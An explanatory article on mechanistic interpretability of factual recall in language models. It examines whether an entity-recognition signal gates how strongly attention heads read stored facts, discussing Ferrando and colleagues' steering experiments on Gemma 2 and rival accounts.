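# Attention gating of factual recall in language models

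## How a language model retrieves a fact about an entity

A large language model stores facts about people, films, cities and other named things in its parameters during training, and can recall them when asked. If a user asks which sport Michael Jordan played, the model answers basketball. If the user asks the same question about a made-up player, the model either guesses a sport or replies that it has no information. Inside the model, some attention heads, which are units that copy information from earlier words to later ones, draw far less on an invented name than on a famous one. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found this in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They compared players, films, songs and cities about which the model got at least two test facts right with others about which it got every fact wrong. A year earlier, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran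 and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, had found that Meta's Llama 2 models more often gave false answers when the heads drew weakly on the name in the question.

Attention gating of factual recall is one explanation of the difference. An internal signal of whether a name is familiar controls a gate, which changes how much stored information the model reads out without changing the information itself. A second explanation is that attention only carries whatever knowledge is there, and little comes through for an invented player because the model has little stored. A third is that recognition mainly affects whether the model answers at all, in which case the fact may well be retrieved intact but the model still refuses to answer. These explanations are hard for a user to tell apart because the answer is missing in each case. Distinguishing them requires some knowledge of what an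 attention head computes and how a fact gets from the name to the answer.

The entity is the named thing a question is about, and the attribute is the fact the model has to supply, such as a player's sport or birthplace.

### Tokens, layers and heads

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, splits the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea into four: Piet, ro, Men and nea. For every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. This vector starts out as a fixed embedding of the token and then passes through a few dozen layers, each of which adds two things to it:

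new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position without access to the others. Many researchers treat MLPs as memories in which particular input patterns retrieve particular stored content. A layer's attention output is the sum of what its heads (32 in Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open model) copy from the same position and earlier ones. Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions.

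After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position of the prompt by an output matrix, which gives one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A token whose logit exceeds another's by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to come next.

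In the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the name ends three words before the position where the model has to produce "Apple". Any information the parameters hold about Beats Music has to move from the name to that position, and only attention heads can move it.

### The three-step account of recall

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion) retrieve facts, using about 1,200 fill-in-the-blank prompts for each model. In their account, the last token of the name accumulates attributes of the entity in the early and middle layers, a process they call enrichment. Meanwhile, the relation that the prompt expresses, ownership in the case of Beats Music, reaches the final position. In the upper layers, attention heads at the final position,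 called extraction heads, use the relation to pick the matching attribute out of the enriched name.

The last token of the name has this role because it is the only one in the name that can attend to all the others. To see what its vector holds at a given layer, Geva and colleagues multiplied the vector by the output matrix, as if it came from the last layer, and looked at which tokens ranked highest. For "Iron Man", at layer 40 of the 48 in GPT-2, these included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger, Tony and Stark. They then measured what share of the top 50 tokens for each entity appeared among the less common words of Wikipedia passages about it. At the last token of the name, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the share at the other positions they checked. They acknowledge that the projection is only approximate, especially in early layers. They also cancelled the output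 of the early MLPs at that token for ten consecutive layers, which cut the share by about 88%. Cancelling the attention output cut it by less than 30%, so the attributes seem to come mostly from the MLPs.

To study extraction, Geva and colleagues applied the same projection to the attention output at the final position and checked whether the top word was the answer the model went on to give. In GPT-2, it was in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for the MLP outputs. Blocking attention from the final position to the name made the answers worse. The heads select the right attribute even when other words are more prominent. That attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the vector at the entity's last token, but first in the attention output. Some of this selection is built into the heads' weights. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J,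 they found a head whose weights by themselves mapped part of the name to the attribute. Part of the stored fact may therefore lie in the head that reads from the name's position, not only in the vector there.

The same year, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues) studied a much narrower task in finer detail in a series of posts called *Fact Finding*. They had Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, name the sports of 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football. Each prompt began with one solved example, about golf. In this model, the first two layers combine the tokens of the name at its last token. This step is necessary because, for most athletes, the surname alone does not determine the sport. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a representation of the athlete from which a linear function can extract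 the sport. The team calls this stage lookup. A handful of heads, most notably head 20 in layer 16 (L16H20), then extract the sport by attending from the final position to the last token of the name.

The team tested the account by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones. When they replaced the whole extraction stage with a fixed linear classifier built from the weights of L16H20 and the output matrix, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. After they also simplified the earlier stages, the MLPs up to layer 6 were still enough for about 85% accuracy, and additional layers raised it to 94%.

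Researchers also gave the model an athlete's name with no question around it, and could still recover the sport from the last token with only a small loss of accuracy. The model therefore looks up the sport when the name appears, whether or not the prompt asks for it, and a separate step determines how the result is used. Gating depends on this separation, because if the model retrieved a fact only when using it, a gate would have nothing to block.

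When the heads did not attend to the name, they mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text or to a line break, which the team describes as resting positions. This happened even with athletes the model had learned facts about, because some heads specialise. One was consistently important only for baseball players, and another mainly for basketball players. If a single head does not attend to a name, that is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned nothing about the entity.

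Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, and the team at Google DeepMind kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. The DeepMind team used this threshold to reduce lucky guesses, noting that with three sports to choose from, the model could guess correctly for about 333 of a thousand unknown athletes. Neither project therefore shows what happens in the three steps when a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues first confirmed that the versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters have a similar circuit, then compared familiar and unfamiliar names.

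The account dates from 2023, and later work has complicated the lookup stage in particular. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, find that retrieving a typical fact takes several layers and can also use a backup route. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons that each give access to one entity. Suppressing such a neuron makes the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity but barely affects its recall of facts about others. The effect was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and less consistent in the other models. The division into enrichment at the name and extraction by later heads has held up better, and the dispute over gating concerns extraction.

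### What one head contributes

An attention head computes queries, keys and values by multiplying residual-stream vectors by learned matrices. It computes a query at the position that receives information, and a key and a value at each position that might supply it. The key is used for matching, and the value is the content to copy. Each supplying position gets a score *s*, which is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by the square root of their number of dimensions. A softmax over all the scores turns them into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head multiplies each value by its weight and sums the results, then multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream.

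Because the result is a sum, each source position has its own share in it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues isolate the share of the name in this way, and Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, define the contribution of an entity's last token along similar lines. With *x* for the vector at that token, *w* for its attention weight, and *V* and *O* for the head's value and output matrices:

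contribution of the entity = *w* × (*xVO*)

The weight *w* determines how much the head copies, and the transformed value *xVO* determines what it copies. A gate changes *w*. If the model never learned much about the entity, *xVO* contains little information about it.

How strongly does a change in the score move the weight? Write *R* for the sum of *e* raised to the score, taken over every position other than the entity's. The softmax gives

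*w* = e^*s* / (e^*s* + *R*), and therefore *w* / (1 − *w*) = e^*s* / *R*

The left side of the second equation is the odds that the head attends to the entity rather than to anything else. Adding δ to the entity's score while leaving the other scores fixed doesn't change *R* and multiplies the odds by e^δ, so a negative δ shrinks them. The effect on the weight depends on its starting value. Lowering the score by 2 divides the odds by about 7.4, which reduces a weight of 0.6 to about 0.17 but a weight of 0.99 only to 0.93. A recognition signal of constant strength could therefore barely change one head's attention to the entity and nearly eliminate another's.

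Attention weights add up to 1, so when attention to the entity falls, the difference spreads over the other positions in proportion to the weights they already had. In many heads, most of it goes to the first token, one of the resting positions. This complicates experiments that block attention to the entity, because removing the entity before the softmax also raises every other weight, and the damage might come from that increase. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by setting the entity's weight to zero after the softmax, which leaves the other weights unchanged and the total below 1. The paper studies how Qwen3-8B copies a name from the prompt rather than how it recalls a stored fact, but the arithmetic of the weights is the same.

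### Three ways to lose the same answer

An invented example shows how the three explanations differ. Suppose a single head supplies a basketball player's sport, and full attention to his name (*w* = 1) would add 5 to the logit of "basketball". Nothing else in the model raises that logit. For any athlete, the rest of the model gives "football" a logit of 2 and the opening of "I don't know" a logit of 1. Normally the head attends to the name with a weight of 0.6, which adds 0.6 × 5 = 3.0, so "basketball" has the highest logit.

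Suppose the name does not register as familiar, and a gate lowers its attention score by 2. The odds of attending to it fall from 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 to 1.5 × e^−2, or about 0.20, which gives a weight of about 0.17. The head now adds about 0.84. "Football" gets the highest score, although everything the model had stored about the player is still there.

(b) The weight is still 0.6, but the model has learned less about the player, so full attention to his name would add only 1.4. The head again adds 0.84, and "football" again scores highest.

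(c) The weight and the content are both unchanged, so the full 3.0 arrives. But another part of the model has raised the logit of "I don't know" from 1 to 4, so the model outputs "I don't know".

| Case | Attention weight | Worth at full attention | "basketball" | "football" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal recall | 0.60 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 1 |
| (a) Gate lowers the weight | 0.17 | 5.0 | 0.84 | 2 | 1 |
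| (b) Little stored content | 0.60 | 1.4 | 0.84 | 2 | 1 |
| (c) Refusal outbids the fact | 0.60 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 4 |

The head's contribution is the same in (a) and (b), but the repairs differ. Restoring the attention weight to 0.6 recovers the answer in (a). No attention weight can recover it in (b), because even a weight of 1 contributes only 1.4, which is less than the 2 for "football". In (c) the head needs no repair, and removing the push towards refusal restores the answer.

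Real cases can combine low attention with weak content. Suppose the weight drops to 0.17 and the content is also worth only 1.4. The head then adds about 0.24, and restoring the weight to 0.6 raises this to 0.84, which is still too little. Measured attention would fall just as in (a), but the model would have lost the answer even without that fall. Lower attention to unfamiliar names is therefore consistent with gating but does not establish it. Establishing it also requires knowing what the heads would have added if they had attended.

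The example is also simplified in that it has only one head. The team at Google DeepMind found that, in Pythia, much of the effect of five other important heads depended on the output of L16H20 at the name, so the contributions of different heads are not independent.

### Patching, latents and steering

Experiments on these questions use three techniques. One is activation patching, in which the experimenter runs the model on two prompts, copies an internal vector from the first run into the second, and checks how the second run's output changes. If it changes to match the first run's output, the copied vector carried the information responsible for the difference between the two outputs. Ferrando and colleagues copied vectors from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones and measured how much this closed the logit gap between the two runs.

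Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, used patching to check the order of the steps in four newer models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, Agarwal replaced the vector at the final position of a prompt asking for, say, the capital of France with the vector from a prompt about the capital of Japan. In early layers, this switched the output to the donor prompt's answer (Tokyo, here) in about 2.4% of cases, while replacing the vector at the country's name switched it in 90 to 100%. In late layers, replacing the final-position vector switched the output in 88 to 97% of cases, and replacing the vector at the name did so in only 2 to 4%. Information about the entity therefore moves to the final position somewhere between these layers. Agarwal also copied final-position vectors between prompts that differed only in the relation, so that a prompt for the capital of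 France received the vector from one for its language. The output switched to the donor's answer ("French") 10 to 16 layers earlier than it did when the donor prompt had a different entity. The relation therefore reaches the final position before the entity information does, as Geva and colleagues described. The prompts were short fill-in-the-blank texts, some of them about plurals and past tenses, and the experiments do not identify which attention heads move the information.

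Patching moves whole vectors, each of which holds many things at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that breaks a residual-stream vector into simpler parts. It is trained to rebuild the vector as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many of them, so that only a few are active on any given token. Each direction, together with its level of activity, is called a latent. Researchers can often describe a latent in plain words by looking at the texts on which it is active. Ferrando and colleagues found one latent that is active on names the model does not recognise, including "Michael Joordan" and a made-up Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", and another that is active on their real counterparts. These two latents are candidates for a recognition signal.

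Such a description rests on correlation. To test whether a direction has a causal effect, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the residual stream during a run, *x* + α*d*, and compare the result with an unsteered run and with runs that add a random direction of the same size. Steering at the last token of a name can change the attention weight, the content the head would copy, or both, because the head computes the entity's key and value from the same *x*. If the steered model no longer gives the answer, that alone does not show that attention was responsible.

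## The view that recognition turns attention to the entity up or down

According to the gating view, a model may have facts stored about an unfamiliar name, but its extraction heads attend so weakly to that name that few of those facts reach the answer. Ferrando and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this view. They kept the name the same and changed only the recognition signal, and attention to the name fell or rose as expected if recognition gates attention. Comparing famous names with obscure ones can't settle the matter because the two groups differ in much more than familiarity. For instance, famous names are more common in the training text, and the model has usually stored more about them.

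### Finding a recognition signal

The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a collaborative database. For players, they collected birthplaces, birth dates and teams. They used six attributes for films, including the director, cast and duration, and four each for cities and songs. They turned each attribute into an unfinished sentence for Gemma 2 to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and scored the completions with approximate string matching.

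The researchers discarded entities with exactly one correct attribute, which fell between the known and unknown groups. This removes some lucky guesses, since a model can often guess a city's country from its name. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some labels will still be wrong, because the model may guess two attributes correctly or may have stored facts about an entity that the questions don't cover. The rule is also stricter for some types of entity. The model must get every attribute wrong for an entity to count as unknown, and a film can have six attributes while a player has only three. These problems don't matter much for comparing the two extremes, which was the purpose, but the results provide little evidence about partly known entities.

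The researchers then ran Gemma 2 on these prompts and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each name. To split the recorded vectors into latents, they used Gemma Scope, a published collection of sparse autoencoders that covers every layer of the Gemma 2 models. In these autoencoders a latent is exactly zero until its input passes a learned threshold, so it is either active on a token or not. Each latent received a separation score:

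separation score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

A latent scores 1 if it is active on every known entity and on no unknown ones. They reversed the subtraction to find latents for unknown entities.

The researchers wanted latents that respond to every type of entity, not only to basketball players, so they scored each latent separately on the four types and kept only its lowest score. A latent that scored 0.9 on players, 0.8 on films, 0.7 on songs and 0.1 on cities would therefore rank below one that scored between 0.4 and 0.5 on all four, even though its average is higher. The researchers used this ranking to choose the best known-entity latent and the best unknown-entity latent across all layers. They excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, because such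 a latent would not be specific to names.

In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which has 26 layers, the separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. Early-layer latents tended to work for only some types of entity, and those that worked for all four types were in the middle layers. The top known-entity latent was in layer 13 and the top unknown-entity latent was in layer 15.

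This timing is consistent with a gate, which has to act before the extraction heads read from the name. In the first version of the paper, from November 2024, Ferrando and colleagues report that information starts flowing to the final position at about layer 15 in this model and layer 25 in the 9-billion-parameter one. The larger model's top latents are in layers 22 and 21, so in both models the signal is already present when the heads read from the name.

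### Finding the heads that read from the name

To locate those heads, the researchers used activation patching. In their illustration, "LeBron James joined the" leads the model to "Lakers", and "Wilson Brown joined the", about an invented player, leads it to "Warriors". They copied a vector from the LeBron James run into the Wilson Brown run and computed

recovered share = (Lakers logit − Warriors logit, after patching) / (Lakers logit − Warriors logit, in the LeBron James run)

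A share of 1 means the patched run favours "Lakers" as much as the original run did. At 0 the two teams are level, and without a patch the share is negative because "Warriors" is ahead.

They did this for the residual stream at different positions and layers, and then for the output of each attention head at the final position. Two heads in the smaller model mattered for all types of entity: head 5 in layer 18 (L18H5) and head 3 in layer 20 (L20H3). The tokens whose logits each head raises most show that it copies more than one kind of fact. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 raised "Clippers" and "Raptors", both teams he has played for, and L20H3 raised "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both heads raised "Reggae" and "Jamaican". Some of the raised tokens are odd, such as "Volkswagen" for the German town of Detmold.

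Patching a head's whole output can't show whether its attention weights or the content it copies caused the difference between the runs, so Ferrando and colleagues also compared the attention weights. From the final position, L18H5 and L20H3 attended more to the last token of known entities than to that of unknown ones. They call this difference large and show it in charts, but don't give a number in the text.

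This comparison alone is weak evidence for a gate. The vectors for a well-known player's name and an invented one differ in many ways, and a difference unrelated to recognition might make the well-known name match the head's query better.

### Steering the signal up and down

The steering experiment deals with this problem. The researchers added the direction of the top unknown-entity latent to the residual stream at the last token of known names, which reduced attention to those names. Adding the direction of the top known-entity latent to unknown names increased attention to them. These changes appeared in many heads in the later layers, most clearly in the extraction heads.

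For comparison, they also steered with a random vector of the same length and with a randomly chosen latent from layer 15. The February 2025 revision, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR, added statistical tests and a third model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In each test, Ferrando and colleagues compared a recognition latent with one of ten random latents. They applied both at the same layer and strength on 100 prompts, and checked whether the recognition latent shifted average attention to the name further in the expected direction. The table shows how many random latents each recognition latent beat by a statistically significant margin.

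| Model | Top known-entity latent (raises attention) | Top unknown-entity latent (lowers attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The effect is convincing in both directions in the smallest model. In Gemma 2 9B, the top unknown-entity latent did hardly better than chance. The second-ranked latent beat nine of the ten random ones, which is some support, although testing a second candidate also makes a chance success more likely. In Llama, the weaker result is for the known-entity latent. The tests average over all heads after steering, so they could easily understate an effect concentrated in a few extraction heads. They also don't show how large the change was, only that it was unlikely to be noise.

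The opposite movements of attention are, I would argue, the best part of the evidence.

Adding one of the two directions raised attention to the name, whereas both should have lowered it if steering simply damaged the vector there. The researchers steered only the last token of the name but counted attention to all of its tokens in these tests, so a shift from "James" to "LeBron" would have left the total unchanged and can't explain the result.

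The experiments still lack a stronger control than random latents, since most latents in a sparse autoencoder have nothing to do with names. Steering with latents that are also active on names, such as those for German towns or professional athletes, would show whether recognition in particular affects attention or whether any direction related to entities can.

The Llama result adds some support because the model has a different architecture and the autoencoders come from a separate collection, Llama Scope. But the attention evidence still appears to depend on three models, all from 2024 and none with more than 9 billion parameters. A later forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, notes that the original work tested only English and extends this kind of steering to other languages, but it uses the same small model.

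### How the signal could change attention

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the recognition latents act through the key at the name's position. The arithmetic is simple if one leaves out details such as position encoding. With *K* for the head's key matrix, the key at the name is *xK*, and steering adds α*dK* to it. If *q* is the query at the final position and *n* the number of dimensions, the attention score changes by

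δ = α × (*q* · *dK*) / √*n*

and the odds of attending to the name are multiplied by e^δ, as before. The strength α is the same for every head, but *q* and *K* are not. One signal can therefore nearly close some heads and leave others alone, which fits the finding that the extraction heads respond most. For the unknown-entity direction to lower attention, *q* · *dK* has to be negative in those heads.

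This could be checked directly in the weights by multiplying the latent's direction by the key matrix of L18H5 and comparing the result with the queries that the head typically produces. Ferrando and colleagues rely on the steering result instead, but steering could also reduce attention to the name by changing the query. L20H3 reads from the name several layers after the point of steering, and other heads in between can copy the altered signal to the final position, where L20H3 computes its query.

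In the first attention layer after steering, only the vector at the name has changed, so any change in attention there has to come from a change in the key. In later layers, the query may also have changed, so an experimenter would have to hold it at its unsteered value and see whether attention still falls. Both kinds of change act as a gate, but in a prompt with two names, a changed key affects attention to one name, whereas a changed query could reduce attention to both.

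### The objection that the steering was too strong

Steering can push the residual-stream vector into a state it never reaches in normal use, and the model's reaction may then reveal little about how it ordinarily works. This is a serious concern for the study's refusal experiments, which used a coefficient α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector. For the attention measurements averaged over prompts, Ferrando and colleagues used 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama. They don't state the coefficient used for their charts of the two extraction heads.

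If twice the vector's length is 400 to 550, its length is roughly 200 to 275, and a coefficient of 100 is 36% to 50% of that. The estimate applies to the smaller Gemma model and assumes that its base and chat versions have vectors of similar length.

The length of the added direction matters because Gemma 2 rescales each vector to a standard size before the heads compute keys and values from it, so a longer addition leaves less of the original. Suppose the two are at right angles. At the strength used for attention, the addition is half as long as the original vector, and rescaling leaves the original part, including the stored facts, at 1/√(1 + 0.5²), or 89%, of its former size. At the strength used for refusals, the addition is twice as long as the original, and the figure is 1/√(1 + 2²), or 45%.

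A random direction of the same length causes about the same loss, so the random controls largely address this part of the objection. Dilution also can't explain why the known-entity latent raised attention.

An example in the paper, though it covers only one question, suggests that a coefficient of 100 is also well within the range where the model produces sensible text. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B where Leo Barnhorst, a player it did not know, was born, and raised the coefficient in steps of 100. Without steering, the model answered Berlin. At 100 it answered Germany, and at 200 it declined for the first time. From 700 upwards most replies began with stray characters, and by 800 the model was calling the player "Leo Barnhart". In the forum post on other languages, steering Arabic prompts at three times the normal strength or more produced stray words in German, Spanish,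 Polish and Dutch.

The controls show that the direction matters, but not that the model moves this far along it without steering. Ferrando and colleagues compare their steering coefficient with the length of the vector, not with the latent's usual activity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unfamiliar name normally brings the unknown-entity latent to an activity of 25, which lowers the head's attention score by 0.5 and reduces a weight of 0.6 to 0.48. Steering at 100 would lower the score by 2 and reduce the same weight to 0.17, making a mild influence look like an on-off switch. The real numbers could give more support to the gating view.

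A better test would be to delete the unknown-entity direction. If this direction reduces attention when the model reads an unfamiliar name, deleting it should increase attention, and the size of the increase would show how much the direction contributes in normal operation. The researchers did delete the direction in their refusal experiments, by editing the weights so that no part of the model could write to it, but they report attention only for experiments in which they added directions.

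### From attention to recall

In their abstract, Ferrando and colleagues describe the work on attention as "an initial exploration into the mechanistic role of these directions". In the main text they go further and conclude that the latents help to regulate attention "and thereby their ability to extract attributes". They measured the effect on attention, but the effect on extraction is an inference, since they do not report whether the logit of the correct answer fell along with the attention.

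This inference is reasonable because the patching results show that these heads account for much of the difference between the two runs, and a head that attends less to a name copies less from it. The effect on the answer depends on how much attention drops and on what other heads supply.

The refusal experiments can't fill this gap. They steered the chat model with a coefficient four to five times as high, and they steered both the name and the tokens after the question. In Llama, the known-entity latent raised attention to unfamiliar names in most of the tests but did not reduce refusals.

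The choice of entities also limits the study. The unknown entities were by definition those about which the model got every question wrong, so when steering raised attention to their names, there may have been no facts for the heads to extract. To show that a gate withholds knowledge, a study would need entities whose facts the model demonstrably has but to which its heads attend weakly.

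## The view that attention carries whatever knowledge is there

If a model never learned anything about Wilson Brown, the invented basketball player, enrichment adds no team to the vector at the last token of his name, so attending more strongly to that token cannot produce one. What might be called the carrier view holds that extraction heads pass on whatever information a name's vector contains, and that they attend weakly to an unfamiliar name because little in its vector matches their queries. On this view, the model would lack the answer even if the heads attended strongly.

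No research group has defended this view against gating. A reader has to piece it together from studies of other questions, and three of the main ones appeared before Ferrando and colleagues published their steering results.

### Wrong answers with and without the fact at the name

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) investigated where in the recall process wrong answers arise. They gave three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank questions from the ParaRel dataset, each with one correct answer. They counted only words with a capital letter as answers, so the models always had to name something, which largely keeps refusals out of the results.

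For each wrong answer, the researchers projected the MLP output of every layer at the last token of the entity's name onto the vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues had done. If the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved the fact and that later attention heads had failed to select it. If it never ranked that high, they attributed the error to enrichment. The correct answer also met this threshold for the vast majority of the questions that the models answered correctly.

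| Model | Questions answered correctly | Errors from too little enrichment | Errors from failed selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (chat version) | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The enrichment errors fit the carrier view well. They tended to involve obscure entities, and the wrong answers often made no sense. The attention output at the final position also failed to favour the correct answer over other attributes. Yu and colleagues consider this unavoidable because heads can't select an answer that earlier layers never supplied. Their explanation is close to the claim that weak attention is a by-product, although it concerns the heads' output rather than their attention weights.

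The researchers also tested the classification causally. They added random noise to the embeddings of the name, kept the cases where this made the model prefer the correct answer, and exchanged single MLP and attention outputs between the noisy and original runs. The outputs that mattered most came from lower-layer MLPs for enrichment errors and from upper-layer attention for selection errors. The noise also helped far less often with enrichment errors, as one would expect if the model had not stored the fact. The wrong answer stayed ahead in 86% of the samples for enrichment errors, compared with 45% for selection errors.

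The selection errors are a problem for a broad version of the carrier view. In Llama 2 and Pythia, most errors occurred even though the correct answer had reached the name, so attention does not always carry the knowledge that is there. But these errors aren't evidence of a recognition gate either. Their entities were more strongly associated with both the correct and the wrong answer than the entities in enrichment errors were, and the association with the wrong answer was stronger. The heads seem to have selected a competing attribute of an entity the model had some information about. The carrier view is therefore more defensible as an account of unfamiliar entities than of wrong answers in general.

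The exact percentages are uncertain because a correct answer can reach the top 1% in some layer by luck. If its rank were random and independent in each of Llama 2's 32 layers, this would happen 1 − 0.99³² = 28% of the time, and some enrichment errors would be counted as selection errors. Correcting for luck would raise the share of enrichment errors in Llama 2 from 22% to about 30%, so most errors would still be selection errors. The contrast between Pythia and GPT-J is harder to explain, because the two models are similar in size and accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has less general knowledge, but the projection, which they acknowledge is approximate, may also work less well in that model.

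### What the name reveals before any question

If the answer depends mainly on how much the model has stored about an entity, the vector at the name should predict how well the model will answer. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested this on 3,472 entities, with about five questions for each. They first measured what share of the questions each model answered correctly. Then they gave the model only the words "This document describes" and the name, and averaged the vectors at the name's last token over three neighbouring layers, about three quarters of the way through the model. With *z* for that average after rescaling, and θ for a list of learned weights, their probe computes

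predicted accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ · *z*))

Across six models, the probe's predictions for entities it had not seen in training correlated with measured accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, which accounts for about 34% to 46% of the variation. Wikipedia page views, a common measure of an entity's fame, correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. Probes trained on these questions also predicted the accuracy of biographies written by Pythia 12B and the chatbot Vicuna 13B, with correlations of about 0.6.

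The prompt contained no question, so the probe could not rely on anything the extraction heads did in answering one. This is good evidence that the name's vector reflects how much knowledge the model has, but weaker evidence for the carrier view, because a recognition signal would also predict accuracy. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, the recognition latents are active about halfway through the layers, well before the depth Gottesman and Geva probed. They also acknowledge that the probe doesn't identify which facts about an entity the model has learned.

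Another version of the probe, based on the vocabulary projection, gives some indication of what the probe picks up. Tokens that raised the predicted accuracy included "Senator", "Players" and "Movie", while those that lowered it were often numbers, abbreviations and word endings. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the vectors of little-known entities contain less information and therefore promote less meaningful tokens. Alternatively, "Senator" may simply mark a type of entity that the model tends to answer questions about accurately.

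Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that the facts themselves are present. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, they trained linear probes to predict the answer to a particular question from the name's vector. For facts that three Llama and Qwen models could already recall, the best probes ranked the right token first, out of the whole vocabulary, 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

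One of Gottesman and Geva's experiments counts against the carrier view. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia paragraphs about one entity at a time, and its accuracy on other entities fell, although the probe's scores for those entities stayed about the same. They then selected 85 entities for which this mismatch was clear, where average accuracy had dropped from 0.50 to 0.24. When they took the vectors at the name from a middle layer and inserted them into the second-to-last layer of the same fine-tuned model, accuracy returned to within about 0.01 of its original level. The facts were still in the model's representation of the entity, but the layers in between had kept the model from stating them. The experiment doesn't show whether attention heads or MLPs were responsible, and the cause was fine-tuning, not unfamiliarity.

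### How a model without the fact still names a sport

When the model knows nothing about a player, it usually still names a sport. The question alone can supply a plausible answer, so naming a sport need not mean that the model retrieved anything about him. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied 106 prompts in Pythia 2.8B, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and found that the model produces the answer by adding separate contributions. Subject heads draw attributes from the entity's name, often regardless of the question. Relation heads attend to the words of the question and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as a range of sports, without favouring the right one. Mixed heads do both. The MLPs at the final position also mostly raise the scores of possible answers to the question.

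In this invented example, the numbers are the amounts that each source adds to the logits of four words after "plays the sport of".

| Source | "basketball" | "football" | "tennis" | "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| The name of a well-known player | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Total for the well-known player | 7.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Total for an unknown player | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

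The question by itself favours football, and the well-known name by itself puts basketball only slightly ahead of Chicago. Only basketball gets strong support from both, and the softmax over these four options gives it a probability of 93%. The unknown player's name adds nothing, so the model gives football a probability of 50%. That answer contains no information about him, even though it looks like a failed attempt to recall his sport. Heads that attended more to his name would not add any information, because they would be multiplying a contribution of zero.

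A real mixed head, L22H15, behaves similarly. For the prompt about Michael Jordan, it added 0.40 to the logit of "basketball" from his name, barely more than the 0.35 it added to "football". It added 1.08 to "games" and 1.03 to "basketball" from the words of the question. In total, it raised "basketball" the most, by 1.43.

Across all the prompts, relation heads supplied 24% of the correct answer's logit and MLPs 30%, so more than half came from parts of the model that mostly respond to the question. To check that relation heads don't depend on the entity, Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the top five between prompts about different athletes. On average, the swap did not make the model worse at naming the right sport. The separation was less clean in the larger Pythia 6.9B, where some relation heads did favour the correct sport because earlier heads had copied information from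 the name to the words of the question.

Popovič and Färber's results in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* also suggest that much of what the heads deliver comes from outside the name. They recorded each head's contribution just before four newer Llama and Qwen models named the second of two related entities, and trained probes to identify which of five relations connected the pair. The probes were right about 90% of the time when given the heads' full contributions, but only about 65% of the time when given just the part from the first entity's last token, compared with 20% for guessing. Even the 65% may partly reflect the type of entity, since a star's name makes "constellation" a likely relation. Because the probes classify relations and don't measure whether the heads deliver the correct answer, the results support the division of sources that Chughtai and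 colleagues describe but not the claim that an unknown name contributes nothing.

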